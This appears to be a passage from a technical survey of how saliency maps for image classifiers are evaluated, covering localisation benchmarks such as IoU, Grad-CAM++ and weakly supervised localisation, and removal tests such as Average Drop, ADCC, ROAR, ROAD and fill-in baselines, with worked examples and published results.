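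## Localisation benchmarks: does the map fall on the object?

A localisation benchmark compares a saliency map with an outline of the object, not with the classifier, so the out-of-date explainer that missed the white circle in the sunglasses pictures could still do well on one. Even so, localisation is the most common test of saliency maps, partly because large datasets already include hand-drawn boxes around the objects.

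### From a map to a box

To turn a map into a box, researchers choose a threshold, keep the pixels with values above it and draw the tightest rectangle around them. They then compute the rectangle's intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU above 0.5 usually counts as a success, and the localisation error is the percentage of images that fail.

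Suppose the annotated box around a dog measures 100 × 100 pixels. A predicted box of 120 × 120 that contains it has an IoU of 10,000/14,400, or 0.69, and counts as correct. A 60 × 60 box around the dog's head has an IoU of 0.36 and counts as wrong, even if the head alone is enough to classify the image.

The IoU can change with how the box is drawn and which threshold is used. If a map covers the dog perfectly but also has one bright spot 110 pixels to the right, the tightest box around everything is 210 × 100 pixels, and the IoU falls to 0.48. Some researchers avoid this by boxing only the largest connected patch. Raising the threshold shrinks the marked region, which can also change the box.

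### The masking model on ImageNet

Dabkowski and Gal set the threshold at 0.5 and boxed the whole marked region. If an image had several annotated boxes, a match with any one of them was enough. Their comparison on ImageNet's validation images uses GoogLeNet as the classifier:

| Method | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Masking model | 36.9 |
| Feedback, a search for the few activations that keep the class score high | 38.7 |
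| Excitation backprop, another backpropagation method | 39.0 |
| Pixel gradients | 41.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask search | 43.1 |
| A box always placed in the centre | 46.3 |
| CAM | 48.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance back through the network | 57.8 |
| A box around the whole image | 59.7 |

The central box covers half the image's area and ignores the picture's content, yet it beats two of the published methods. Dabkowski and Gal attribute this to the many ImageNet photographs that have a large object in the middle. The last row supports this. A box around the whole image has an IoU above 0.5 only when the annotated box fills more than half the image, so about 40% of the images must contain an object that large.

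The central box, which is placed without using the image's content, succeeds on 53.7% of the images. The masking model succeeds on 63.1%, a lead of 9.4 percentage points, and pixel gradients lead the central box by 4.6 points. The central box's score also depends on the images and the procedure. On images that Phang and colleagues held out from ImageNet's training set, its error was 68.1%, worse than the 50.9% for a box around the whole image.

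The masking model's error rate is only 1.8 points lower than the feedback method's. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a difference in procedure could easily account for it. Dabkowski and Gal took the other methods' error rates from Fong and Vedaldi, who had tried several ways of thresholding the maps and obtained slightly lower errors than the original papers. This probably favoured the other methods, because the masking model had a single fixed threshold. But a fixed threshold is only a small disadvantage for a masking model. Phang and colleagues found that most of their masking models gave values close to 0 or 1, in which case almost any threshold marks the same region.

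Dabkowski and Gal also gave the masking model the true label of each image. This is reasonable when testing only localisation, because otherwise a wrong classification would count as a failure to find the object. But when the classifier predicts the wrong class, a map for the true label doesn't explain that prediction.

With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the localisation error was 36.7%, only 2.4 percentage points above the figure Dabkowski and Gal cite for a VGG network trained on annotated boxes. With AlexNet, whose masks are larger, the error was 39.8%. If AlexNet needs more evidence, as Dabkowski and Gal suggest, its larger masks increased the error even though they correctly showed what the network uses.

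### Grad-CAM++ on PASCAL VOC

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested localisation on PASCAL VOC 2012 with a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on that dataset. They included an image only if at least one of its annotated classes was among the network's top five predictions. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, marked the pixels above a threshold and compared these pixels directly with the annotated box, without drawing a box of their own:

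$$\mathrm{Loc} = \frac{\text{marked pixels inside the box}}{\text{area of the box} + \text{marked pixels outside the box}}$$

If the box has an area of 100 pixels and the map marks 60 pixels inside it and 20 outside, the score is 60/(100 + 20) = 0.5. A perfect outline of the object rarely scores 1, because objects rarely fill their boxes. An exact outline of a bird that fills 60 of the 100 pixels would score 0.6, and a map that also covered the empty corners of the box would score higher.

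These are the mean scores, for which higher is better:

| Threshold | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the same threshold to both methods for fairness, but a shared threshold favours the brighter map. Suppose a dog's head covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel box and its body covers another 50. Two maps give the head a value of 1, but the first gives the body 0.4 and the second gives it 0.2. They rank the pixels identically and differ only in how quickly the values fall off. At a threshold of 0.25, the first map marks the whole dog and scores 0.7, while the second marks only the head and scores 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, both score 0.7.

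In the published scores, the two methods are almost level at a threshold of 0, which marks every pixel with a positive value, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the lower values of Grad-CAM's maps over the object. If each method is scored at its best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ gets 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.33, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.10. Either method might score higher at a threshold the paper doesn't report.

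The remaining advantage is also uncertain because Grad-CAM++ scored about five points below Grad-CAM in the segmentation test by Dong and colleagues, which used the same network (VGG-16) and dataset (PASCAL VOC 2012).

### Several objects of the same class

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ partly for images with several objects of the same class, but they do not score those images separately. Their evidence for an advantage on such images consists of example pictures for VGG-16 and, in the appendix, for AlexNet and ResNet-50.

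The VOC test includes images with several objects, but its formula combines all the boxes for a class. If a large dog's box covers 80 pixels and a small dog's covers 20, a map that fills the large box and misses the small one entirely scores 0.8. A method can therefore have a good average score and still miss some of the objects, which is the fault Grad-CAM++ was meant to correct.

Dabkowski and Gal's procedure can even penalise a map for covering every object. Suppose each seal in the two-seal picture has a 100 × 100 pixel box, with a 50-pixel gap between the boxes. A mask of both seals produces a single 250 × 100 box, which fails because its IoU with either seal's box is 0.4, while a mask of one seal passes. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would use only images with several objects of the class, give each method its own best threshold and count how many of the objects each map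 highlights.

### Two scores and three kinds of map

The masking model's error of 36.9% and Grad-CAM++'s score of 0.38 can't be compared, because the first is a failure rate and the second is a mean overlap (IoU). A method with an IoU of 0.4 on every image has a mean of 0.4 and an error of 100%, while a method with 0.7 on half the images and 0.1 on the rest has the same mean but an error of 50%. The two papers also used different photographs, classifiers and ways of marking the region. Dabkowski and Gal's table includes CAM but not Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test a masking model.

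Even a shared benchmark would compare different kinds of map. Grad-CAM++ produces smooth blobs, while a masking model tends to cover the whole object with a sharp edge. Pixel gradients and searches for a sufficient region often mark only fragments. Scoring maps by the boxes drawn from them favours blobs, since a round patch over a dog can give a good box without following the dog's outline. It also penalises fragments, however well they explain the classification.

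A blob may not lie over the pixels that produced it, because a cell can depend on more of the image than the square beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) examined this by changing the image in small steps, following the gradient, until a chosen output of the network fell. Their map shows how much each pixel changed, after some blurring. They applied the method to single cells of the last feature maps to see which pixels each cell's information came from.

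When a ResNet-101 network processed a photograph of a bear, some grid cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. In the shallowest of the face recognition networks, cells depended mostly on the areas beneath them, but in deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid drew on the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-type maps can be misleading in deep networks. Their evidence is a few pictures made with their own saliency method, so it doesn't establish how often the displacement is large enough to matter.

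### What was left of the progress over CAM

Localisation scores also depend on tuning. Weakly supervised object localisation means finding objects after training only on image labels, without bounding boxes. Research on it began largely with CAM, whose maps tend to cover only an object's most distinctive part. Later methods try to spread the map over the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the training images or erasing the strongest features during training. The best reported result rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. These figures count an image as correct only if the network both classifies it correctly and finds the object.

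Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that this progress was illusory. The methods do not train on boxes, but each has settings, such as how much of the image to hide, that researchers had chosen by looking at localisation results, in some cases on the test images. The annotated boxes therefore influenced the methods, and newer methods with more settings had more opportunities to benefit from this tuning.

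The threshold was one of these settings. CAM used 20% of the map's highest value, a later method used 15%, and others searched for a value or didn't report one. The newer methods produce fuller maps. On a picture of a duck, CAM's map peaks at the face, while two later methods spread theirs over the body. But when each map is given its own best threshold, the boxes are about equally good. The pattern is similar for Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC, although some of the gap between them remains.

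For boxes, Choe and colleagues' remedy is to report accuracy at the threshold that works best for each method. Where the data include exact outlines, they use pixel average precision (PxAP), which combines all thresholds. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map marks. As the threshold $\tau$ falls, recall rises, and each gain in recall counts in proportion to the precision at that point:

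$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{precision}(\tau_l)\,\big[\mathrm{recall}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{recall}(\tau_{l-1})\big]$$

A five-pixel image could have three object pixels, with map values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two background pixels, with values of 0.5 and 0.1. The first two object pixels each add a third to recall at a precision of 1. Lowering the threshold far enough to include the third also includes one background pixel, so precision falls to 3/4. PxAP is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 0.92. Within one image, only the order of the pixel values matters, so the dimmer of the two invented dog maps would score as well as the brighter one.

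PxAP and box error can disagree. Of the six masking models that Phang and colleagues trained with a single goal, the one with the highest PxAP, 64.2%, also had the highest box error, 41.2%. (They measured the two on different datasets.)

Choe and colleagues then tuned CAM and five later methods in the same way, trying 30 random combinations of settings for each on the same small set of annotated images, separate from the test images. The experiments covered three networks and three datasets and took about 9,000 GPU hours. The table gives averages over the networks. The ImageNet and CUB figures are percentages of correct boxes, and the figures for OpenImages, which has exact outlines, are PxAP.

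| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob, no training | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method on each dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the tuning images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Averaged over all three datasets, the best of the later methods beat CAM by 0.2 points. An extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), revised the scores and tested each network at the end of training instead of at its peak, because accuracy fluctuates early in training and a peak may be noise. All five later methods then averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM. The revised box score also draws a separate box around each connected patch and counts the best match, so a mask of both seals would no longer fail, although a mask of one would still pass.

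With ResNet-50, Choe and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64.2% for CAM on ImageNet, or an error of 35.8%. Dabkowski and Gal's table lists an error of 48.1% for CAM with GoogLeNet and 36.7% for their own masking model with ResNet-50. This doesn't show that CAM is as good as the masking model, since Choe and colleagues used 10,000 of the validation images, tuned CAM with annotated boxes and gave it the best threshold in hindsight. But the two CAM figures differ by 12.3 percentage points, more than the 11.4 points between CAM and the masking model in the original table. A ranking of unequally tuned methods may therefore be weak evidence of which method is better.

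The last row of the table matters most for explanation because its maps locate objects best but explain no classifier's decision. They come from a simple network that Choe and colleagues trained to mark the object, using the images meant for tuning, about five to ten per class. The network has no connection to any classifier under study, yet it did better than CAM and all its successors on every dataset. On CUB and OpenImages, one or two annotated images per class were enough to overtake CAM.

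### When a correct map has to miss the object

Choe and colleagues also prove that image labels alone can be insufficient for localisation. They imagine an ideal map that gives each patch of an image the true probability of the class, given what the patch shows. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head gives "duck" a probability of 0.9, a patch of water 0.6 and a patch showing a duck's feet 0.5. Feet are rarely visible in photographs of ducks, while water is common. No threshold can then mark the feet without marking the water. A threshold that separates the object from the background exists only if

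$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{object patch})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{background patch})} \geq 1$$

for every pair of an object patch and a background patch that occurs.

In these photographs, water is better evidence of a duck than feet are, and a classifier trained on them may well use it. If it does, a map that highlights the water explains the classifier correctly, but the correlation is still a defect in the data for anyone who wants to locate ducks. Choe and colleagues propose to correct it by adding more pictures of ducks' feet and of water without ducks. These would improve the localisation score by producing a classifier that relies less on water, so the new map would describe a different classifier.

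### Better localisation without better faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both localisation and faithfulness on brain scans. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one normally and the other with an added term that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping or cropping an image should flip or crop its map in the same way. Neither version saw the tumour outlines during training.

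The consistency term improved localisation. The brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of the images, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's total brightness inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. The three faithfulness scores, which change the image in the order given by the map and record the classifier's response, did not agree:

| Score | Normal training | With consistency term |
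|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that the maps moved towards the tumours without becoming generally more faithful. The insertion and deletion scores changed by less than they varied between the five patient splits (standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07), so the data are also compatible with no change in faithfulness. The two versions are also different classifiers, and a deletion score can rise because a classifier copes better with damaged images, even if its maps are no worse. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one type of network, one saliency method and one random seed. Their results show that localisation can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness, but not how often this happens.

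The results are most striking for pituitary tumours, where both versions classified over 94% of images correctly, but the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in only 7% of them with normal training and 13% with the consistency term. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, from cues such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The localisation score therefore cannot distinguish maps that misrepresent the classifier from maps that correctly show it using the surroundings.

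Zhang and Günther found a similar split between localisation and faithfulness when they compared saliency methods on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. They measured how much each map overlapped the annotated object and how fast the classifier's performance fell when they removed the pixels the map rated highest. Higher scores are better on both measures. FullGradCAM combines gradients from all layers, and the element-wise version of Grad-CAM does not average gradients over positions.

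| Method | IoU, threshold 0.3 (%) | IoU, threshold 0.7 (%) | Removal score, 10% of pixels | Removal score, 50% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8 | 10.2 | 0.267 | 2.256 |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | 40.2 | 10.7 | 0.252 | 2.124 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8 | 13.1 | 0.253 | 2.289 |
| FAME | 46.1 | 10.8 | 0.425 | 2.167 |

FullGradCAM had the best overlap at every threshold, but when the researchers removed only the top 10% of pixels, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and much worse than FAME. Element-wise Grad-CAM had slightly better overlap than ordinary Grad-CAM at every threshold but did slightly worse on removal, whatever share of pixels was removed. Zhang and Günther give a reason for not trusting overlap alone: "not all parts of the object are important for classification".

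## Removal experiments: does the decision depend on what the map marks?

A removal experiment tests a saliency map against the classifier instead of an outline drawn by people. Researchers hide the parts of the image that the map marks, or keep only those parts, and record how the class probability changes. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, a map that marks the snow can do well in this test even though it misses the bear. The two 2017 papers each introduced a removal measure, and each paper's method did well on its own measure.

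### Average Drop and its companions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply the image by its saliency map, pixel by pixel, so that areas with low values go dark. They then compare the classifier's confidence in the class for this masked image, $O_i$, with its confidence for the whole image, $Y_i$. Average Drop is the mean percentage lost over $N$ images:

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\ Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

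In the paper's example, confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop of 50%. If confidence rises, the drop counts as zero. A second measure, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. This can happen when the surroundings are distracting. The third, the win rate, is the percentage of images on which confidence falls less with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM.

In each pair of numbers below, Grad-CAM++ comes first and Grad-CAM second:

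| Network | Dataset | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Win rate of Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 62.75 / 82.86 | 8.24 / 3.16 | 86.56 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 36.84 / 46.56 | 17.05 / 13.42 | 70.72 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 28.90 / 30.36 | 22.16 / 22.11 | 60.51 |
| AlexNet | VOC 2007 | 29.16 / 45.82 | 19.76 / 14.38 | 72.79 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 19.53 / 28.54 | 18.96 / 21.43 | 61.47 |
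| ResNet-50 | VOC 2007 | 16.19 / 20.86 | 19.52 / 21.99 | 58.61 |

The advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM shrinks as the network gets more accurate. On ImageNet, the gap in Average Drop is 20 points for AlexNet, 10 for VGG-16 and 1.5 for ResNet-50. The architecture may explain this just as well as the accuracy. Unlike the other two networks, ResNet-50 uses global average pooling, so small patterns don't fade in its Grad-CAM maps, and Grad-CAM++ has less to correct.

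On VOC, Grad-CAM raised the classifier's confidence more often than Grad-CAM++ did for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, even though Grad-CAM had the worse Average Drop. These results are compatible because a tighter map may remove distractions more often, but it lowers confidence more when it removes something the classifier uses.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also notice that Average Drop is lower for more accurate networks, whichever method makes the map, and suggest that the metric might help in training networks that generalise better. A simpler explanation is that more accurate networks are less affected by darkening the image. Average Drop can therefore be used to compare two methods on the same classifier, but a lower value for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet doesn't mean that the ResNet-50 maps are more faithful.

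### Cropping to the marked region

Dabkowski and Gal wanted a measure that adversarial masks couldn't exploit, so they crop the image instead of masking it. They draw the tightest rectangle around the whole marked region, stretch its contents to the classifier's input size and compute

$$s(a, p) = \log(\max(a,\ 0.05)) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class for the crop. Lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22, or about −1.16. The whole image with the same probability would score 0.22. The floor of 0.05 keeps very small crops from dominating the result.

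For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the mean scores were:

| Region | Score |
|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 |
| Pixel gradients | 0.451 |
| Box always placed in the centre | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

These means are all positive, probably because GoogLeNet gives the correct class a very low probability on some images, and the logarithm turns those low probabilities into large values.

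The central box covers half the image, which contributes $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, to its score. The rest, 1.34, comes from the probabilities and is almost the same as the whole image's 1.37. Nearly all of the central box's advantage over the whole image therefore comes from discarding half the picture, whatever that half contains. Compared with the central box, the masking model improves the score by 0.33 and pixel gradients improve it by 0.19.

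Dabkowski and Gal conclude that the masking model does about as well as the annotated boxes. But the masking model's training objective also penalises area and includes $-\log p$ as its preservation term, computed on a masked image instead of a crop. The model was therefore trained to lower nearly the same quantity for the same classifier, while pixel gradients had no training at all. Its good score shows that this training generalises to new images and from masks to crops, but is not independent evidence that its maps are more faithful.

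The training objective has a removal term that the crop score lacks, so the two can rank maps differently. In the two-seal example, suppose that each seal fills a tenth of the image and that a rectangle around both fills a quarter. A crop to one seal, with a probability of 0.9, scores −2.20, and a crop to both, with a probability of 0.95, scores −1.34. The one-seal crop has the lower, and so better, score, although the masking model is trained to cover both seals.

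The rectangle can also make the score favor a wrong map when the evidence surrounds the object. For the polar bear classifier that relies on snow, a correct map marks snow on every side of the bear, so the rectangle is the whole image and the score can't fall below zero. A map that wrongly marks the bear gives a smaller rectangle, which probably still has some snow in its corners. If that rectangle fills 30% of the image and the probability stays at 0.9, the wrong map scores −1.10, which is better than any score the correct map can get.

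### Maps that mark everything

A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its Average Drop is zero, the best possible result. This could favor Grad-CAM++, because removing negative gradients tends to make its maps fuller than Grad-CAM's.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated this objection and kept the same share of top-rated pixels from both methods' maps. They hid the rest and plotted the remaining confidence for each share. Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every share. Since both methods revealed equal areas, larger maps can't explain this result, and Grad-CAM++ seems to rank the pixels better. The curve doesn't show how much of the gap in Average Drop comes from the ranking and how much from brightness.

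It also doesn't fix Average Drop for anyone who reports it without such a check. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, used Fake-CAM to demonstrate the problem. This map is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, its Average Drop was 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.38 for ResNet-50, far better than any real method's. Fake-CAM also increased confidence on 42% to 48% of the images, depending on the network. Such a tiny edit presumably raises confidence about as often as it lowers it, and every rise is counted, however small.

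As a remedy, Poppi and colleagues combine Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the mean value of the map, so a map that marks everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is a harmonic mean, which is low if any of its three parts is low:

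$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Fake-CAM's ADCC is close to zero. Poppi and colleagues tested the real methods on six networks. The table gives their results as percentages, this time with Grad-CAM first and Grad-CAM++ second. The last two columns show the deletion and insertion scores, which are measured by removing or adding single pixels in the map's order.

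| Network | Average Drop (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.4 / 32.9 | 15.7 / 26.3 | 53.5 / 75.7 | 11.1 / 8.8 | 19.6 / 36.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.9 / 17.9 | 23.0 / 44.6 | 70.0 / 74.2 | 13.4 / 12.3 | 41.5 / 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 / 12.8 | 22.2 / 44.0 | 75.3 / 75.9 | 17.5 / 14.1 | 48.5 / 53.5 |
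| ResNet-101 | 29.4 / 11.4 | 22.5 / 43.9 | 76.4 / 76.3 | 18.7 / 15.0 | 47.5 / 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.1 / 11.1 | 25.6 / 48.7 | 76.1 / 73.2 | 20.7 / 17.1 | 50.3 / 56.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.1 / 9.7 | 25.5 / 46.3 | 77.6 / 74.6 | 20.5 / 17.6 | 61.0 / 62.9 |

Grad-CAM++ maps are on average 1.7 to 2 times as bright as Grad-CAM maps. When the score penalizes brightness, the two methods are nearly equal on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and Grad-CAM leads on both ResNeXt networks. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so brightness doesn't help, and Grad-CAM++ scores better on both tests for all six networks. This supports the result from the equal-area curve. Grad-CAM++ probably ranks pixels somewhat better than Grad-CAM, but by less than Average Drop suggests.

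The two papers report similar Average Drops for Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 30.36 and 32.99, but different ones for Grad-CAM++, 28.90 in its own paper and 12.82 in the later one. Poppi and colleagues don't discuss the difference. It may come from the software or from how each group rescaled the maps. Rescaling affects the result because a map's values set how dark each pixel becomes. Given this discrepancy, the shrinking gap in the original results may not hold for better networks in general.

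ADCC has weaknesses too. It treats a smaller map as better by definition, so a correct map of snow that fills most of a picture gets a poor complexity score. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) also tested an uninformative map, HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Multiplying an image by HalfCAM only darkens the image. Yet on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

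HalfCAM's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. If darkening lowers the confidence by 10%, the formula gives an ADCC of 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73, about the same as Grad-CAM++'s score on the ResNeXt networks.

### Removing pixels in order, with and without retraining

Deletion and insertion avoid the problem of brightness, but insertion can still give a high score to an uninformative map. Fake-CAM gives almost every pixel the same value, so the order in which insertion adds the pixels is arbitrary. With VGG-16, it still had an insertion score of 35.7, far above Grad-CAM's 19.6. It did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 32.9 against 11.1.

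A more general difficulty is that an image with many missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

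Their solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they replace the highest-rated pixels in all training and test images with the mean colour, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Because the new network is trained on images with the same fill-in, only the missing information can lower its accuracy. They repeat this with 10% to 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks at each level.

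Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the uninformative 75% were gone and they began removing the informative features.

In tests by Hooker and colleagues on three large sets of photographs, pixel gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank image) were no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine maps from several noisy copies of the image clearly beat random choice, but ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. The tests did not include Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or masking models, though Phang and colleagues later ran this kind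 of test on their own masking models.

ROAR's main drawback is that the retrained network isn't the one that the map explains. In the polar bear example, if a correct map marks the snow, ROAR removes the snow from every picture and the new network learns to recognise the bear. Accuracy stays high, so the map looks bad. If a wrong map marks the bear, the new network uses the snow and accuracy also stays high, so ROAR doesn't distinguish the correct map from the wrong one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone, which is why they test several shares of removed pixels. Removing a larger share helps only if the extra pixels that the map selects include the other evidence.

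Rong, Leemann and colleagues describe another problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, ROAR paints over it, and the new network can tell the answer from the position of the painted patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

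They separate the two effects with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the shape of the removed region and $x'$ for the altered image,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape alone. The third is the information the shape adds to the altered image. If the fill-in is conspicuous, anyone can see the shape in the altered image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second. The effect could be especially bad for sharp masks such as Dabkowski and Gal's, because a hole in the outline of a seal is easy to recognise.

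The remedy, called ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes its shape hard to detect. Rong and colleagues report that retraining then makes no significant difference. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99% and keeps the original classifier in the test. ROAD's rankings also depend less on whether the test removes the most or least relevant pixels first. These two orders had often given contradictory results.

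Both ROAR and ROAD tend to favour blurry maps over detailed ones. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, InputIBA, whose maps are more detailed. InputIBA did as well as the other two once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both tests. One likely reason is that a network can estimate scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not the middle of a large gap. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce smooth blobs, so their good results on either test may partly reflect their low resolution.

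### Testing the measures themselves

Domeniconi and colleagues compared the measures on images where they knew which pixels mattered. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with random colour, size, angle and position. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help the networks classify the shapes. The networks were about 99% accurate, and the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct map.

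One study made maps with ten methods for four networks and measured how similar each map was to the correct one. A good measure should give its best scores to the most similar maps. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with similarity of all the measures tested. It also came last on FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset in which researchers can remove parts of a bird, such as the beak, to find out how much each part matters.

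ARCC, which they proposed by replacing Average Drop with ROAD in ADCC, had the highest correlation on the shapes. Their ROAD score is the classifier's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels minus its confidence after removing the most relevant, averaged over four shares of pixels removed. Because ROAD depends only on the pixels' relevance ranking, it can't detect a map that is too bright. When they brightened a Grad-CAM++ map without changing the ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

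Average Drop came last on both datasets, which is fairly strong evidence against it, but two details call for caution. The printed formula divides the drop by the confidence for the masked image instead of the whole image. This is probably a misprint, but if the software does the same, a few near-zero confidences would produce very large drops and could weaken the correlation. Domeniconi and colleagues also took the CAM-type maps from an early stage of each network, where such maps are noisy, instead of the usual last convolutional layer.

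The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. Many of the shapes are small, so a score that rewards small maps has an advantage on this dataset. On FunnyBirds, the two measures performed about equally well. The correct map also marks every pixel of a shape as important, although a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. High accuracy on these images shows that the network uses the shape, but not which part of it.

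### When the fill-in decides the result

The results of all these tests depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fill-ins, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the fill-in.

They prove that the ranking of methods depends on the fill-in even with a linear classifier. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, so methods that take both into account, such as occlusion and RISE, get the best deletion scores. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the pixel's value, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad do best. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two fill-ins measure different properties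 of the classifier.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network had learned to handle, so a method can score well by quickly making a strange image look normal. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images.

No existing fill-in both removed information well and kept the images ordinary. With most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the fill-in covered the whole image. A generator makes more realistic pictures, but if a classifier recognises huskies by snow, the generator would replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues compute a fill-in image that brings the activations just before the network's final layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise than the others, but it has to be computed again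 for every network.

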